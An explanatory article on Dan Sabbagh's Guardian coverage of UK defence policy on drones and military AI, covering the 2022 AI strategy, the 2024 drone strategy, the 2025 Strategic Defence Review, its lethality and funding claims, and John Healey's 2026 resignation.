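# Dan Sabbagh's coverage of UK defence policy on AI, drones and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

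## Sabbagh's reporting and British plans for military AI before 2025

Dan Sabbagh has been the defence and security editor of *The Guardian*, a British daily newspaper, since 2018. He covers the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the government department that runs and equips the armed forces, including its long effort to bring drones and artificial intelligence into service. In 2020 the head of the armed forces speculated on television about robot soldiers. The government published an AI strategy in 2022, a drone strategy in 2024 and, in June 2025, a Strategic Defence Review meant to set the direction of British defence for about ten years.

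Sabbagh covered business and technology before defence. He worked on the magazine *Computing*, reported on finance for *The Daily Telegraph*, and covered telecoms and then media for *The Times*. He joined the Guardian in 2010 as head of media and technology and was its national news editor from 2013 to 2017, according to InPublishing's *Guardian announces new editorial appointments*. He was associate editor at Westminster before moving to defence, according to Press Gazette.

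Sabbagh writes both news reports and signed analyses. In the news reports, he sets out what happened or what a minister or general said, and each claim belongs to the person who made it. If a general predicts that machines will serve in the ranks, for example, Sabbagh vouches only that the general said so. In the analyses, he weighs the facts and argues his own view.

### Drones, autonomy and AI

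"Drone" is the everyday word for what the MoD calls an uncrewed system: a land, sea or air vehicle with nobody aboard. The word applies regardless of who or what controls the vehicle.

The Reaper is a large, armed, remotely piloted aircraft. A crew on the ground flies it over a data link and decides when to release its weapons. The Royal Air Force has operated it since 2007. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Drone Strategy* (2024) reports more than 140,000 flying hours and 1,500 weapons releases in that time.

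An autonomous system carries out some of its tasks without a person directing each step. The Royal Navy's Project Wilton, a case study in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), consists of three boats that hunt for sea mines. One controller sets the mission goal, and the boats then exchange information, revise the plan as they find new threats, and assign new tasks to any free device. A crew can also steer the boats by hand or by remote control, so "autonomous" mainly describes how a machine is operated.

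AI-enabled systems also include software such as Project SPOTTER, described in the same document, which uses machine learning to identify objects in classified satellite images. It monitors chosen locations around the clock for changes, and human analysts interpret them.

Much equipment falls under more than one heading. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), from Parliament's science office, POST, describes a mini-helicopter called Ghost, then on trial in Britain, that can fly itself and uses image-analysis algorithms to identify and track targets. The MoD also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. Its AI strategy has a five-step scale that runs from a machine under full human operation to one that makes independent decisions within goals people have set. But the strategy also calls tiny hand-launched drones "autonomous", although their autopilot follows a predefined path, which is only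 the third step, the execution of pre-set tasks. An official count of "autonomous" systems could therefore include some fairly simple machines.

### The robot soldiers article

In November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, gave Sky News an interview about the forces Britain would need in the 2030s. Sabbagh's Guardian news report on the interview spread widely because of the number of robots Carter mentioned. Carter imagined a future force of 120,000 and suspected that 30,000 of them "might be robots, who knows?" The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* also quotes those words.

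Other outlets picked up the Guardian's story, and some of their headlines were more definite than the general's own words. Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* does report him stressing that he was not setting a firm target. His "robots" also included remote-controlled machines, so he was not forecasting 30,000 autonomous armed machines.

The total is also odd because an army of 120,000 that included 30,000 robots would have 90,000 people, some 16,000 more than the army had at the time. Gizmodo's *UK Defense Chief Says Army Could Have 30,000 Robots by the 2030s* cites Guardian figures of 73,870 troops against a goal of 82,050, after years of trouble with recruitment. Carter may have been counting reservists, whose importance he stressed to the BBC the same day. Taken at face value, though, his figures imply a bigger army with robots added, at a time when the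 army could not fill its existing posts. When the BBC asked whether the army would shrink, he said no decision had been made.

Carter was also making a case for money. The MoD had made robot warfare a large part of a multi-year budget bid (Gizmodo said five years, while The Independent reported that military chiefs expected a three-year settlement). Because of the pandemic, the Treasury had dropped its long-term spending review and was preparing a one-year budget. Carter argued that modernisation needed long-term investment because it meant setting aside some "industrial age" equipment to pay for its replacement. He called the talks constructive but did not know whether the government would approve the bid. Since he was still negotiating, it seems fair to read the 30,000 as an illustration of what the money might buy. He told viewers to think less about numbers and more about the effect a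 force could achieve.

The Guardian's article was reassuring about human control over firing. It gave the example of the i9, a drone then in development that flies indoors, uses AI to find and identify targets, and carries two shotguns. MoD policy required a human operator to give the order to shoot. The i9 was designed for storming buildings, one of the most dangerous jobs soldiers do, where a drone could go in ahead of them. Gizmodo contrasted this with the concern of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, that machines able to choose their own targets would make it easier to go to war.

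Fourteen months later, the British Army (2022) published its own approach to robotic and autonomous systems. It described "aspirations" to spread them widely through the force "over the coming decade or so", the same general aim as Carter's but with a less definite date.

### The AI strategy of 2022

A search found no reports under Sabbagh's byline on the AI strategy of June 2022 or the drone strategy of February 2024, though he may have written some. Both documents are public, and later arguments about what Britain had promised start from them.

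The MoD published the Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, under Ben Wallace as defence secretary. Its stated aim was for the department to become the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation in AI "for our size", a qualifier that makes the claim hard to test. Four objectives sit under it:

- to make defence "AI ready", through skills, better data and computing;
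- to adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
- to strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security;
- to shape the development of AI worldwide in favour of security and democratic values.

For the second of these, the MoD divided the technology in two. "AI Now" meant mature tools that need little adaptation, such as software to manage supplies or predict when vehicles will need repair. Each branch of the forces was to find and buy these itself. "AI Next" meant research that might yield a decisive edge in combat. The centre would lead this work because the technical and policy risks were higher. The department counted more than 200 AI-related research programmes under way, and judged that fitting AI into existing equipment might prove harder than building the AI.

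One of its examples shows that this work was at an early stage. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tested a machine-learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings to speed up planning. The MoD called this the first use of AI on a British Army operation, although the trial took place during an annual exercise. The MoD said the tool produced plans at least as good as the human team's in much less time, but gave no figures for quality or speed.

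The main new institution was the Defence AI Centre, which brought together specialists from the MoD's digital, scientific and procurement branches. Its role was to champion AI across the forces, help develop projects and expand the ones that worked, and supply shared data, tools and expertise. It reached its first working stage in April 2022, two months before the strategy came out, although the strategy's closing chapter still lists this as an immediate priority. A separate policy unit set the rules, most buying stayed with the individual services, and the MoD said that AI in defence had no single overall owner. That arrangement suits a technology with uses from payroll to missile defence, but it makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible if little happens. In 2022 the department wrote that a "step change" was urgently required, and it was still calling for an urgent step change in June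 2026, when it announced a new AI delivery taskforce in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*.

### Human involvement in weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence's companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Under the policy, a person may supervise the weapon in real time or control it beforehand by setting the limits within which it operates.

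This is looser than the rule for the i9, where an operator gave the order to fire. The MoD argues that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than any sailor could react, and that requiring someone to approve each shot would lose the ship. The argument is strong for a defensive gun aimed at incoming missiles. But the policy does not restrict control through advance settings to defensive weapons, or limit how long before an attack, or for how wide an area, a commander may make those settings. The MoD left such questions to case-by-case judgement and to the legal review that every new weapon must pass.

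The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" also qualifies the policy's best-known pledge, that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The MoD describes unacceptable weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. A weapon that picks its own target within limits set by a human could fall outside that description, so the pledge rules out less than it first appears to.

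The department also adopted five ethical principles, including that humans must remain responsible for what AI systems do and that the systems must be demonstrably reliable. A panel of outside experts and officials, which had met three times by the date of publication, advised on the principles but had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued more detailed rules in 2024 in an internal rulebook, JSP 936, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts of the strategy, welcomed the strategy's promise to consider extreme and even existential risks from AI, and asked for an advisory panel devoted to them.

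### The drone strategy, and what remained open

By February 2024 the war in Ukraine had changed the argument. Both sides were using drones in the tens of thousands, and engineers were altering them within days, sometimes hours, as the enemy learned to jam them. The MoD's Defence Drone Strategy, published on 22 February, was an attempt to match that pace in Britain. Its four objectives were faster procurement, a resilient industrial base, common digital standards so that drones from different services could work together, and a culture of innovation. In his introduction James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, repeated Carter's idea without giving a number, writing that uncrewed systems would increasingly supply the "mass" of the forces.

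The 11-page strategy gives no quantity of drones for British forces and no delivery dates. Shephard Media's *UK unveils $5.7 billion uncrewed systems plan with an eye on Ukraine* called it "thin on concrete procurement", which is hard to dispute. The UK Ministry of Defence's press release for the launch, *New UK strategy to deliver drones to armed forces*, did give figures for Ukraine. It counted more than 4,000 drones already given and promised over £200 million of uncrewed systems in the coming financial year. There is a reasonable defence for omitting such figures for British forces, since a drone model may be obsolete within months and a fixed order for thousands could leave them with useless stock. But this is a better reason for not naming a model than for giving no idea of scale.

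The 2022 defence AI strategy set firm dates only for computing and administration: secure cloud storage for secret data by the end of 2022, formal responses from every branch within six months, and a full refresh of the strategy after two years. It gave American, German and French budgets for AI but no British total. *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by the trade body techUK, linked the strategy to a £1.1 billion rise in defence research spending over four years, but that money was for defence research of every kind.

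The funding figure announced with the drone strategy caused confusion. Breaking Defense's *UK launches military drone strategy backed by $5.7 billion funding* (2024) reported that Britain would spend an "additional" £4.5 billion over ten years. The MoD's press release said the strategy was "backed by" at least £4.5 billion, which a reader could easily take for new money. But in the strategy itself, the MoD described over £4.6 billion across ten years as a foundation it already had. The strategy is the better guide, and its wording implies that the launch added nothing to earlier budgets. Spread evenly, the sum is about £460 million a year for all three services, at a time when the MoD's wider equipment plan was £16.9 billion short.

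In April 2025, nine months after the change of government, the defence minister Maria Eagle answered two written questions about the drone strategy. On 1 April she said that the MoD would implement it, with over £4.5 billion "already being invested" (Parallel Parliament, *Uncrewed Systems*, 2025). Asked how much of the £4.6 billion the department had spent, and what it would spend in each remaining year, she replied on 9 April that she would write once the information was available, and that any future spending profile depended on the Strategic Defence Review (also on Parallel Parliament).

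## What the 2025 review promised on drones, AI and software

The review that Eagle was waiting for came out on 2 June 2025. Three outsiders led it: George Robertson, a former defence secretary and head of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) has 62 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Some of the best-known promises appear outside the recommendations, in the body of the text or in the foreword by John Healey, then defence secretary.

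Sabbagh covered the review in two news reports. Petrenko and Kostina (2025) summarised his preview in *UK's strategic review will point to "immediate and pressing" threat from Russia*, an article for Ukrainska Pravda published two days before the review. According to their summary, the 130-page document would describe a "new era of threat" in which drones, AI and other technologies were changing war more fundamentally than ever before. This closely matches the published text, in which the reviewers wrote that technology is changing warfare more profoundly "than at any point in human history". Their introduction makes the milder claim that the change is the greatest in "more than a century", which still ranks drones and AI above nuclear weapons.

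Sabbagh wrote the second report, on publication day, with his Guardian colleagues Kiran Stacey and Peter Walker. Oleniak writes in *UK relies on drone development based on Ukraine's experience* that the report covered an additional £2 billion for drones, a mix of cheap one-way attack drones and costlier reusable ones, a new drone centre, and Healey's statement to MPs that the army would become ten times more lethal. All of this has a basis in official documents, though the £2 billion comes from a press release and Healey's claim was firmer than what the reviewers had written. Sabbagh gave his own verdict in a separate signed analysis.

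### Drones, and a faster way to buy them

The reviewers wanted uncrewed and autonomous systems in the forces "in high numbers over the next five years". Like the 2024 drone strategy, the review gave no figure. Part of their argument was that cheap weapons can now damage or exhaust very expensive ones, so a force that owns only expensive equipment can lose the exchange even when its equipment works. They proposed a "high-low" mix, in which crewed ships, tanks and jets operate alongside larger numbers of cheaper machines.

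The Strategic Defence Review suggested an equipment mix for the army. Crewed vehicles would make up 20% and control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The remaining 40% would be "consumables", a category that includes rockets, missiles and ordinary shells as well as one-way attack drones, so disposable drones would be only part of that share.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. If they refer to numbers of items, the army must already exceed its share of consumables, since it owns far more shells than tanks. If they refer to spending or firepower, the change would be very large. The reviewers wrote only that such a mix "is likely to be necessary" and left it out of their 62 recommendations, so the government's acceptance of all of them does not cover it. But General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, took up the idea in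 a speech that month, according to *Measuring Lethality* (Reynolds and Watling, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank.

The review set out similar plans for the navy and the RAF, but without percentages. The navy's aircraft carriers would fly autonomous aircraft and single-use drones alongside their F-35B jets, and uncrewed vessels would join frigates in tracking Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. The RAF would keep a crewed jet at the centre of its future combat force until AI reached "the necessary levels of capability and trust".

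The reviewers asked for a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, with a first working stage by February 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, a press release issued with the review, narrowed the centre's job to small uncrewed aircraft. The centre would collect knowledge for all three services, track changes in the law and manage dealings with industry. The MoD announced no budget for it and left its organisation to be decided in "the coming months".

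Two further promises concern buying. Both predate the review, whose footnotes trace them to the chancellor's Spring Statement of March 2025. One is to spend at least 10% of the MoD's equipment procurement budget each year on "novel technologies", a term the recommendation does not define, so that large programmes don't absorb the money for quick purchases. Within days the MoD was describing the promise more loosely. Its news story of 5 June, *British Army to increase lethality over the next decade*, gave the figure as 10% of "its budget", which would also include salaries, housing and fuel. The government accepted the reviewers' version. As a rough guide, 10% of the new £11 billion annual budget for front-line kit and other investment would be £1.1 billion.

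The second promise was to sort purchases by how fast the technology changes. The MoD would aim to sign contracts for major platforms such as ships within two years, for upgrades within one year, and for commercial products such as small drones within three months. The new system was due by March 2026. At the time of the review, the department took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the planned improvement, because many of the three-month purchases would be smaller. The targets also cover only the time until a contract is signed, and delivery comes later.

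A member of the review team argued in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that the war in Ukraine had moved innovation from established contractors to startups, which can respond to events at the front. Speed matters because small companies can rarely wait six years for their first order.

### Software and the digital targeting web

The reviewers said little about AI itself. They asked for a protected AI investment fund, without giving its size, and for a group of "Digital Warfighters" by July 2026. These specialists in data, AI and drones would deploy with front-line troops. The reviewers also wanted the MoD to automate at least a fifth of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028. Their main software promise was the digital targeting web, linked networks that would pass a target found by any sensor to the most suitable weapon.

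In a 2026 briefing, POST described the web as having three kinds of component. Sensors, such as radars, satellites and cameras on drones, detect a possible threat. Deciders, who are people working with software, establish what it is and choose a response. Effectors, which may be guns, missiles, aircraft or cyber-attacks, carry out the response. The services have largely developed their equipment separately, but the MoD wants the web to connect any of these components to any other.

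In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a Royal Navy ship detects several enemy drones flying towards a British base on an island. It shoots some down, but others get past. The ship's systems automatically send data on the remaining drones to a nearby headquarters, where staff confirm the threat and order an RAF jet in the area to destroy them. Troops at the base receive the same data, track the drones and prepare their own air defences. The RAF can use the navy's sensor data without anyone having to pass it on by phone or retype a position.

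People make the decision in that example, and POST describes the web as support for human operators. In its other example, about a suspected enemy tank, software matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which is already part of the decision. POST notes that Britain's policy is to keep "meaningful human control" over AI-enabled systems. But the web's main benefit is a shorter interval between detection and attack, which leaves a person less time to check the target. A commander has time to examine one recommendation an hour, but may simply approve them if hundreds arrive.

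The reviewers wanted a basic working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Much depends on its foundations, including a secure cloud for secret data and common technical standards. The reviewers blamed past failures on the loss of central funding, inconsistent standards and a persistent shortage of digital skills. They chose the web partly because a single goal would force the department to fix these problems. POST reported in 2026 that the "Digital Backbone", the programme meant to supply the foundations, was behind schedule. Ukraine's network, DELTA, shows that such a system can work in war. The country's digital ministry credits it with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

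### Reconciling the figures

The government announced several easily confused technology sums within a few days. It published the figure for the web first, on 29 May, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, and the others with the review on 2 June.

| Purpose | Sum | Period | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, including drones | over £4 billion | this Parliament | over £2 billion |
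| Lasers and other directed energy weapons | nearly £1 billion | this Parliament | not stated |
| Digital targeting web | over £1 billion | not stated | not stated |

The Guardian's extra £2 billion is therefore the new part of the £4 billion, so adding the two would count it twice. The report was right to point readers to the smaller number, since the rest was already in the MoD's plans. However, the money was for autonomous systems in general, not just drones. The first two rows make up the "£5 billion" in the MoD's headline. The targeting web appears to be separate, because the same press release lists it among earlier announcements.

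The older money probably includes the funding behind the 2024 drone strategy. Spread evenly, that funding would be about £2.3 billion over a five-year Parliament, close to the roughly £2 billion that was not new in 2025. The MoD has not confirmed the link, and "autonomous" and "uncrewed" may cover different programmes. If the link is real, the review roughly doubled planned spending on drones, which is half the increase the headline implied.

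### Ten times more lethal

No published measure supports Healey's claim about the army, which grew out of a smaller one. In July 2024, in his first public speech as head of the army, Walker set out to double and then triple its lethality. He expected British troops to be outnumbered in any war with Russia, and suggested that a British brigade on the defensive would need to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a far larger formation. Pollard (2024), in *Army*, a written answer to an MP, gave ministers' full support for doubling the army's "fighting power" by 2027 and trebling it by 2030. A month later Pollard (2025), in *Army*, described this as a principle to guide modernisation, not tied to specific programmes or purchases.

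Four months after that, the reviewers urged the army to be "bolder in its ambition" and raise the multiple to ten, measured against a conventional armoured brigade. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, Healey promised MPs that "We will make the British Army 10 times more lethal" by combining drones, autonomy and AI with tanks and artillery. On 5 June the MoD added a timescale of ten years.

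The review called for a tenfold increase in lethality, with the armoured brigade as the baseline, but the MoD did not yet have a way to measure lethality. The reviewers defined it as the forces' combat power and, in a separate recommendation, asked the department to establish a way of measuring it. Reynolds and Watling report that critics derided the review for seeking a tenfold increase in something the department could not yet measure.

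When an MP asked in June 2025 what metric Healey would use to measure lethality, Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, replied that the test would be the ability "to deter, fight, and win", and that the MoD already had internal models and classified simulations. She also pointed to exercises in which the army had cut the time between detecting a target and firing, but gave no figures. In September Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told an MP that work on metrics for the review was under way, and on lethality referred him to Eagle's answer. In October the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked what multiple the army had reached so far. The MoD gave no number in its reply (Beyond the Vote, *Written questions by Obese-Jecty*), but described the tenfold increase as "a trajectory" and repeated the goals for 2027 and 2030.

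That trajectory is steep at the end: if the army trebles its lethality by 2030, it must then more than treble it again by 2035. The reply also mixes two comparisons. Walker's goals compare the army with its own past, while the reviewers compared a new kind of force with a conventional armoured brigade, so an army could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Secrecy is reasonable up to a point, since detailed scores would show Russia where the army is weak. But the MoD could publish what it measures without publishing the results, and Reynolds and Watling show how it might. They define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties, which is easy to calculate after a battle and hard to predict. They advise against any single number, because it would hide the things it depends on: a unit that fires twice as fast, for example,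 also runs out of ammunition in half the time. They propose four measures instead:

- overmatch, the share of British platforms able to threaten the targets they are meant to fight;
- potential, the most a unit could destroy, given its accuracy, ammunition, rate of fire and speed in finding targets;
- endurance, how long a force can keep fighting before it is spent;
- efficiency, the damage done for the cost of the munitions.

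They did not calculate any of the four for the British Army, because the necessary data are not public. That month, the MoD's own account of progress still relied on equipment totals. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, claimed "significant improvements" in lethality and cited the delivery of more than 8,000 uncrewed systems, but a count of purchases is little evidence of what the army can now destroy.

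### Objections to the review

Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, raised the problem of mass, meaning the numbers of people and weapons a country can send into battle and keep replacing. Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, made the argument in full in *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025), which Caithness Business reprinted from The Conversation. He accepted that drones and digital targeting had made armies far more lethal, but argued that drones are of no use without people willing to fight and to operate them. Ukraine still had about 300,000 front-line troops and Russia about 400,000, and by his figures the two sides had together suffered nearly 1.3 million casualties. The review left Britain with 73,000 regular soldiers.

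The reviewers ruled out any cut in regular personnel "even as the forces move to a much greater emphasis on autonomy", and wanted a small increase in the army and 20% more active reserves. One of them defended the approach that September in Chatham House's *I wrote the UK defence review* (2025), arguing that Britain could not restore deterrence by rebuilding "traditional" forces. Britain also expects to fight a major power only alongside its NATO allies, so it does not need to match Russia's numbers alone. These are good answers to the charge that the reviewers ignored the size of the forces, but they are weaker on timing, because the army and reserves would grow only "when funding allows". For the reserves, that most likely meant the 2030s, while the reviewers judged the danger from Russia to be immediate.

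Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, opposed the plans for a different reason. He argued that weapons that put no soldiers at risk make it easier to decide to use force. Drone Wars UK's *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare* (2025) points out that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones just over a decade earlier, and that many states and armed groups now use them, with many civilian casualties. The group expects any new British designs to spread in the same way, and wants Britain to work for international controls instead.

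The government's reply is deterrence. Healey told MPs that Britain prevents wars by being strong enough to win them. This is a serious argument about Russia, which would have to weigh its likely losses before attacking a well-armed alliance. It does not address the cases that best fit Cole's objection, such as air strikes on militants who cannot hit back, where a government with no crews at risk faces less pressure at home to hold off. The spread of drones is weaker evidence for his view, because it shows that more groups can attack remotely, but not how many of those attacks would never have happened without drones. POST notes that the UN raised a similar concern about military AI in 2025.

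King also accused the reviewers of greatly exaggerating what AI and autonomy can do. True autonomy was rare in combat, he wrote, and would remain so, and even swarms of autonomous drones would need programmers and operators behind the front. The reviewers were more careful than this suggests about fighter jets, which they wanted to keep piloted until AI could be trusted, but less careful in claiming that a shift to autonomy would bring "greater accuracy". A scholar of military ethics argues in Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* that technical and human limitations complicate that claim, and that people working with fast AI targeting systems may gradually stop exercising moral restraint. The concern about restraint would remain even if the software became much better, because it is about the people who use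 it.

AI has improved quickly since June 2025, which makes King's forecast that autonomy will stay rare less secure than it looked then. His point about people has held up better. In 2026 POST reported that Britain did not use lethal autonomous weapons. The government's later plans also assume many human operators. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* lists a £2 billion contract to train 60,000 soldiers a year among the schemes to train and equip soldiers to use drones. It also includes Project NYX, which aims to develop autonomous drones to fly with the army's crewed Apache helicopters.

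## The funding gap, from the review to John Healey's resignation

In June 2025 Sabbagh published an analysis of the review in the Guardian. He called the review contradictory because the reviewers described grave threats and then accepted a cautious budget. Yet he saw little harm in raising spending gradually, arguing that Britain faced no direct military attack and that defence reviews are poor at predicting what comes next. He questioned the priority given to nuclear spending but did not discuss the review's plans for drones or AI.

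The contradiction began with the reviewers' instructions. In July 2024 the government told them to make the review "deliverable and affordable" on a path to spending 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026). They could describe any danger they saw but had to fit the response to that budget. In *Will Britain face up to its huge new defence bill?*, Dorman (2026) questioned how the government would fund all 62 recommendations and accused the reviewers of the usual tactic of assuming efficiency savings.

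Sabbagh's first reason for patience, that Britain has not been directly attacked, is a weak one for a member of NATO. Britain would probably join a war that began in Estonia or Poland, even if no missile had landed on British soil. A year after his article, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, cited intelligence assessments that Russia could attack NATO as soon as 2030. Those assessments may prove wrong, but the MoD buys so slowly that a government that waited for certainty would get its ships and missiles too late. The case for waiting is stronger for drones, which quickly become outdated.

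His point about prediction is sound. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* counted the 2025 review as Britain's fourth in five years. But unreliable forecasts are a reason to keep some money in reserve as well as to go slowly. By June 2026 Britain was leading a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz and NATO's Arctic Sentry mission, and it had agreed to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. These commitments added to the demands on an already short budget.

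Official figures give some support to his doubts about nuclear spending. The submarine and warhead programmes took 38% of the MoD's ten-year equipment plan for 2023 to 2033, and their forecast cost had risen by 62% to nearly £100 billion, according to the Institute for Government's *UK defence spending*. This growth leaves less money for everything else, including drones, though it does not by itself show that the deterrent is a bad purchase.

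### The wait for a costed plan

The government promised a Defence Investment Plan (DIP) in autumn 2025 to set out how it would pay for the review, but did not publish it until 30 June 2026. In late 2025 Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, reportedly warned Starmer that the MoD was £28 billion short over the next four years. The Times reported the warning and gave the shortfall as the reason for the plan's delay, according to *Military chief sounds alarm over £28bn MoD ‘black hole’* (Dunton, 2026).

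On 12 January 2026 Knighton told the Commons Defence Committee that the budget could not cover both the existing programme and everything new in the review, as Calibre Defence's *The Answer is No* reported. The committee's chair, Tan Dhesi, said that many MPs were exasperated, and the UK Parliament transcript shows that Knighton agreed with their concerns. He had no publication date for the plan. UK Defence Journal reported that he told the committee there was no point in a plan that the department could not afford or deliver.

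Starmer seems to have been surprised by the shortfall. The Spectator Australia reported that he responded, "I thought this was costed!", which its writer had heard from three senior defence figures. The account is second-hand, but the misunderstanding is easy to believe, since he had asked for an affordable review. However, a Labour figure told the magazine that the reviewers had been clear about funding gaps in the first couple of years, and asking for an affordable review does not establish what each programme will cost.

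In a Commons motion in March, the Conservatives blamed the delay for freezing procurement and preventing Britain from learning the lessons of Ukraine (Parallel Parliament, 2026). James Cartlidge, who had launched the 2024 drone strategy as a minister, moved it. The motion overstated the freeze, because the forces were still receiving uncrewed systems. RUSI's *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan* also noted that many contracts and experiments had gone ahead, but argued that they could not replace a detailed ten-year plan showing where the big investments would go.

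That distinction matters to a drone company deciding whether to build a factory. One trial order may keep its engineers busy for a few months, but the company needs some idea of later orders to justify a production line. According to Newswav's *Blueprint for defence spending will be a ‘step up’, Starmer vows*, the drone maker Stark UK had invested more than £25 million in Britain over the previous 12 months, and its managing director still welcomed a date for the plan because it gave the company "the certainty that we need to invest".

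The small firms that the review was meant to bring in were the least able to wait. In a survey covered by Manx Radio's *UK firms suffering financially as government drags heels on defence investment plan*, most defence technology firms said the delay had harmed them financially. Janes reported that firms had put off decisions and that Aeralis, a British designer of training jets, had gone into administration. Companies that sell to the MoD want it to spend sooner, so their complaints are better evidence that the delay hurt them than of how much it hurt them.

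### Healey's resignation

Healey received the full financial settlement for the plan on Monday 8 June 2026 and resigned that Thursday. In his letter, which UK Defence Journal's *Healey quits as Defence Secretary over funding row* printed in full, he complained that there was too little money and that it was "backloaded", arriving late when the pressure of operations and the need to prepare for war came in the first two years. He wrote that the settlement would force him into decisions that reduced the forces' readiness and increased the risk to personnel on operations.

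In his letter, Healey referred only to "the technology that is changing warfare", without naming drones or AI. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, who resigned the same day, was more concerned with what the money would buy. A larger budget alone would have answered most of Healey's complaint but only part of Carns's. Carns called the draft plan "neither transformative enough nor sufficiently funded", and in his letter, covered by Janes, he raised the point that cheap systems now defeat costly platforms.

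Starmer replied that the plan would give the forces the resources they needed to keep the country safe, according to Fortune (2026). Sabbagh reported on the evidence Knighton gave to a House of Lords committee five days later. Asked whether he agreed with Healey that the plan would mean cuts in operational capability, Knighton replied that his greatest worry was day-to-day funding, which pays for operations, exercises and training, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He said the forces would have to "dial back" their activity without more of it.

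This supports Healey on timing. It also fits a longer pattern. The Institute for Government found that defence capital spending, which covers things such as equipment and buildings, nearly doubled in real terms between 2015/16 and 2023/24, while day-to-day spending fell by 2.4%. Day-to-day budgets fund the training that units need to make good use of new drones.

### The gap in pounds

In his second signed analysis, in June 2026, Sabbagh traced Healey's resignation to years without a costed plan. The MoD had gone three years without an updated long-term investment plan, as Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* notes. Sabbagh's four figures measure different things over different periods, and the last is an offer of money, so they should not be read as a single gap that grew and then shrank.

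| Sum | Period | Average per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| £16.9 billion | ten years | £1.7 billion | shortfall in the existing equipment plan |
| £28 billion | four years | £7 billion | reported shortfall once the review's plans were included |
| £18 billion | apparently four years | £4.5 billion | shortfall left after reductions |
| £13.5 billion | four years | £3.4 billion | extra funding offered to Healey |

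Sabbagh dates the £16.9 billion shortfall to 2022, but it comes from a December 2023 assessment of the MoD's 2023 plan by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The Institute for Government puts the shortfall in the same plan at over £19 billion. Both figures depend on a guess about future budgets, because the government had set none for most of the decade. The MoD assumed that its budget would grow by 0.5% a year above inflation.

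The shortfall rose by two-thirds, from £16.9 billion to £28 billion, but the second figure covers a shorter period, so the annual shortfall roughly quadrupled. Part of the increase reflects a change in what the MoD was counting, since the first figure covers equipment it already planned to buy and the second also covers the review. Economics Observatory's *Does the UK's Defence Investment Plan deliver?* describes the £28 billion as what the MoD said it needed, on top of its previous plan, to implement the review. The figure is well reported but not official. In a later evidence session published by UK Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs that he did not recognise it, and a Treasury minister said there had been no formal request.

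Healey's letter gives no sums in pounds, so it cannot confirm the £18 billion or the £13.5 billion. AJ Bell's *UK PM defends Reeves over Whitehall "wrangling" to get Treasury money* also reports the £13.5 billion offer, and adds that Healey's allies dismissed £3.5 billion of it as "Treasury trickery". The remaining £10 billion is also the most the Treasury had said it could afford, according to Economics Observatory.

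The disputed part was probably a transfer of risk. An MoD official told Janes that the final settlement included £3.4 billion of "increased spending power", created by moving possible costs such as security guarantees for Ukraine off the department's books. The transfer is worth having if the MoD would otherwise have paid those costs, but it provides no cash for a drone order, and it is worth nothing if the costs never arise. On Sabbagh's figures, Healey was £4.5 billion short, or £8 billion without counting the transfer.

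### The targets as shares of GDP

The argument about percentages was a larger one. Four of them matter here:

- 2.5% by 2027, which Starmer promised in February 2025. The government later quoted 2.6%, the extra 0.1% being spending on the intelligence and security services.
- 2.68% in 2030, the level Healey said his settlement would reach.
- 3%, which the government wanted in the next Parliament without naming a year. Healey wanted it in 2030.
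- 3.5% by 2035, which Britain and its NATO allies agreed in summer 2025. A further 1.5% for resilience and security makes up the often quoted 5%.

An MP told the Commons that one per cent of GDP was about £28 billion in 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The reported funding gap is the same size but covers four years. At that rate, the rise from 2.6% to 2.68% is worth a little over £2 billion a year, and going from 2.68% to 3% would take about £9 billion more. Spread evenly over four years, the full £28 billion would have added only a quarter of one per cent of GDP to annual spending. Healey was therefore asking for a faster rise in overall defence spending, beyond what was needed to balance the plan.

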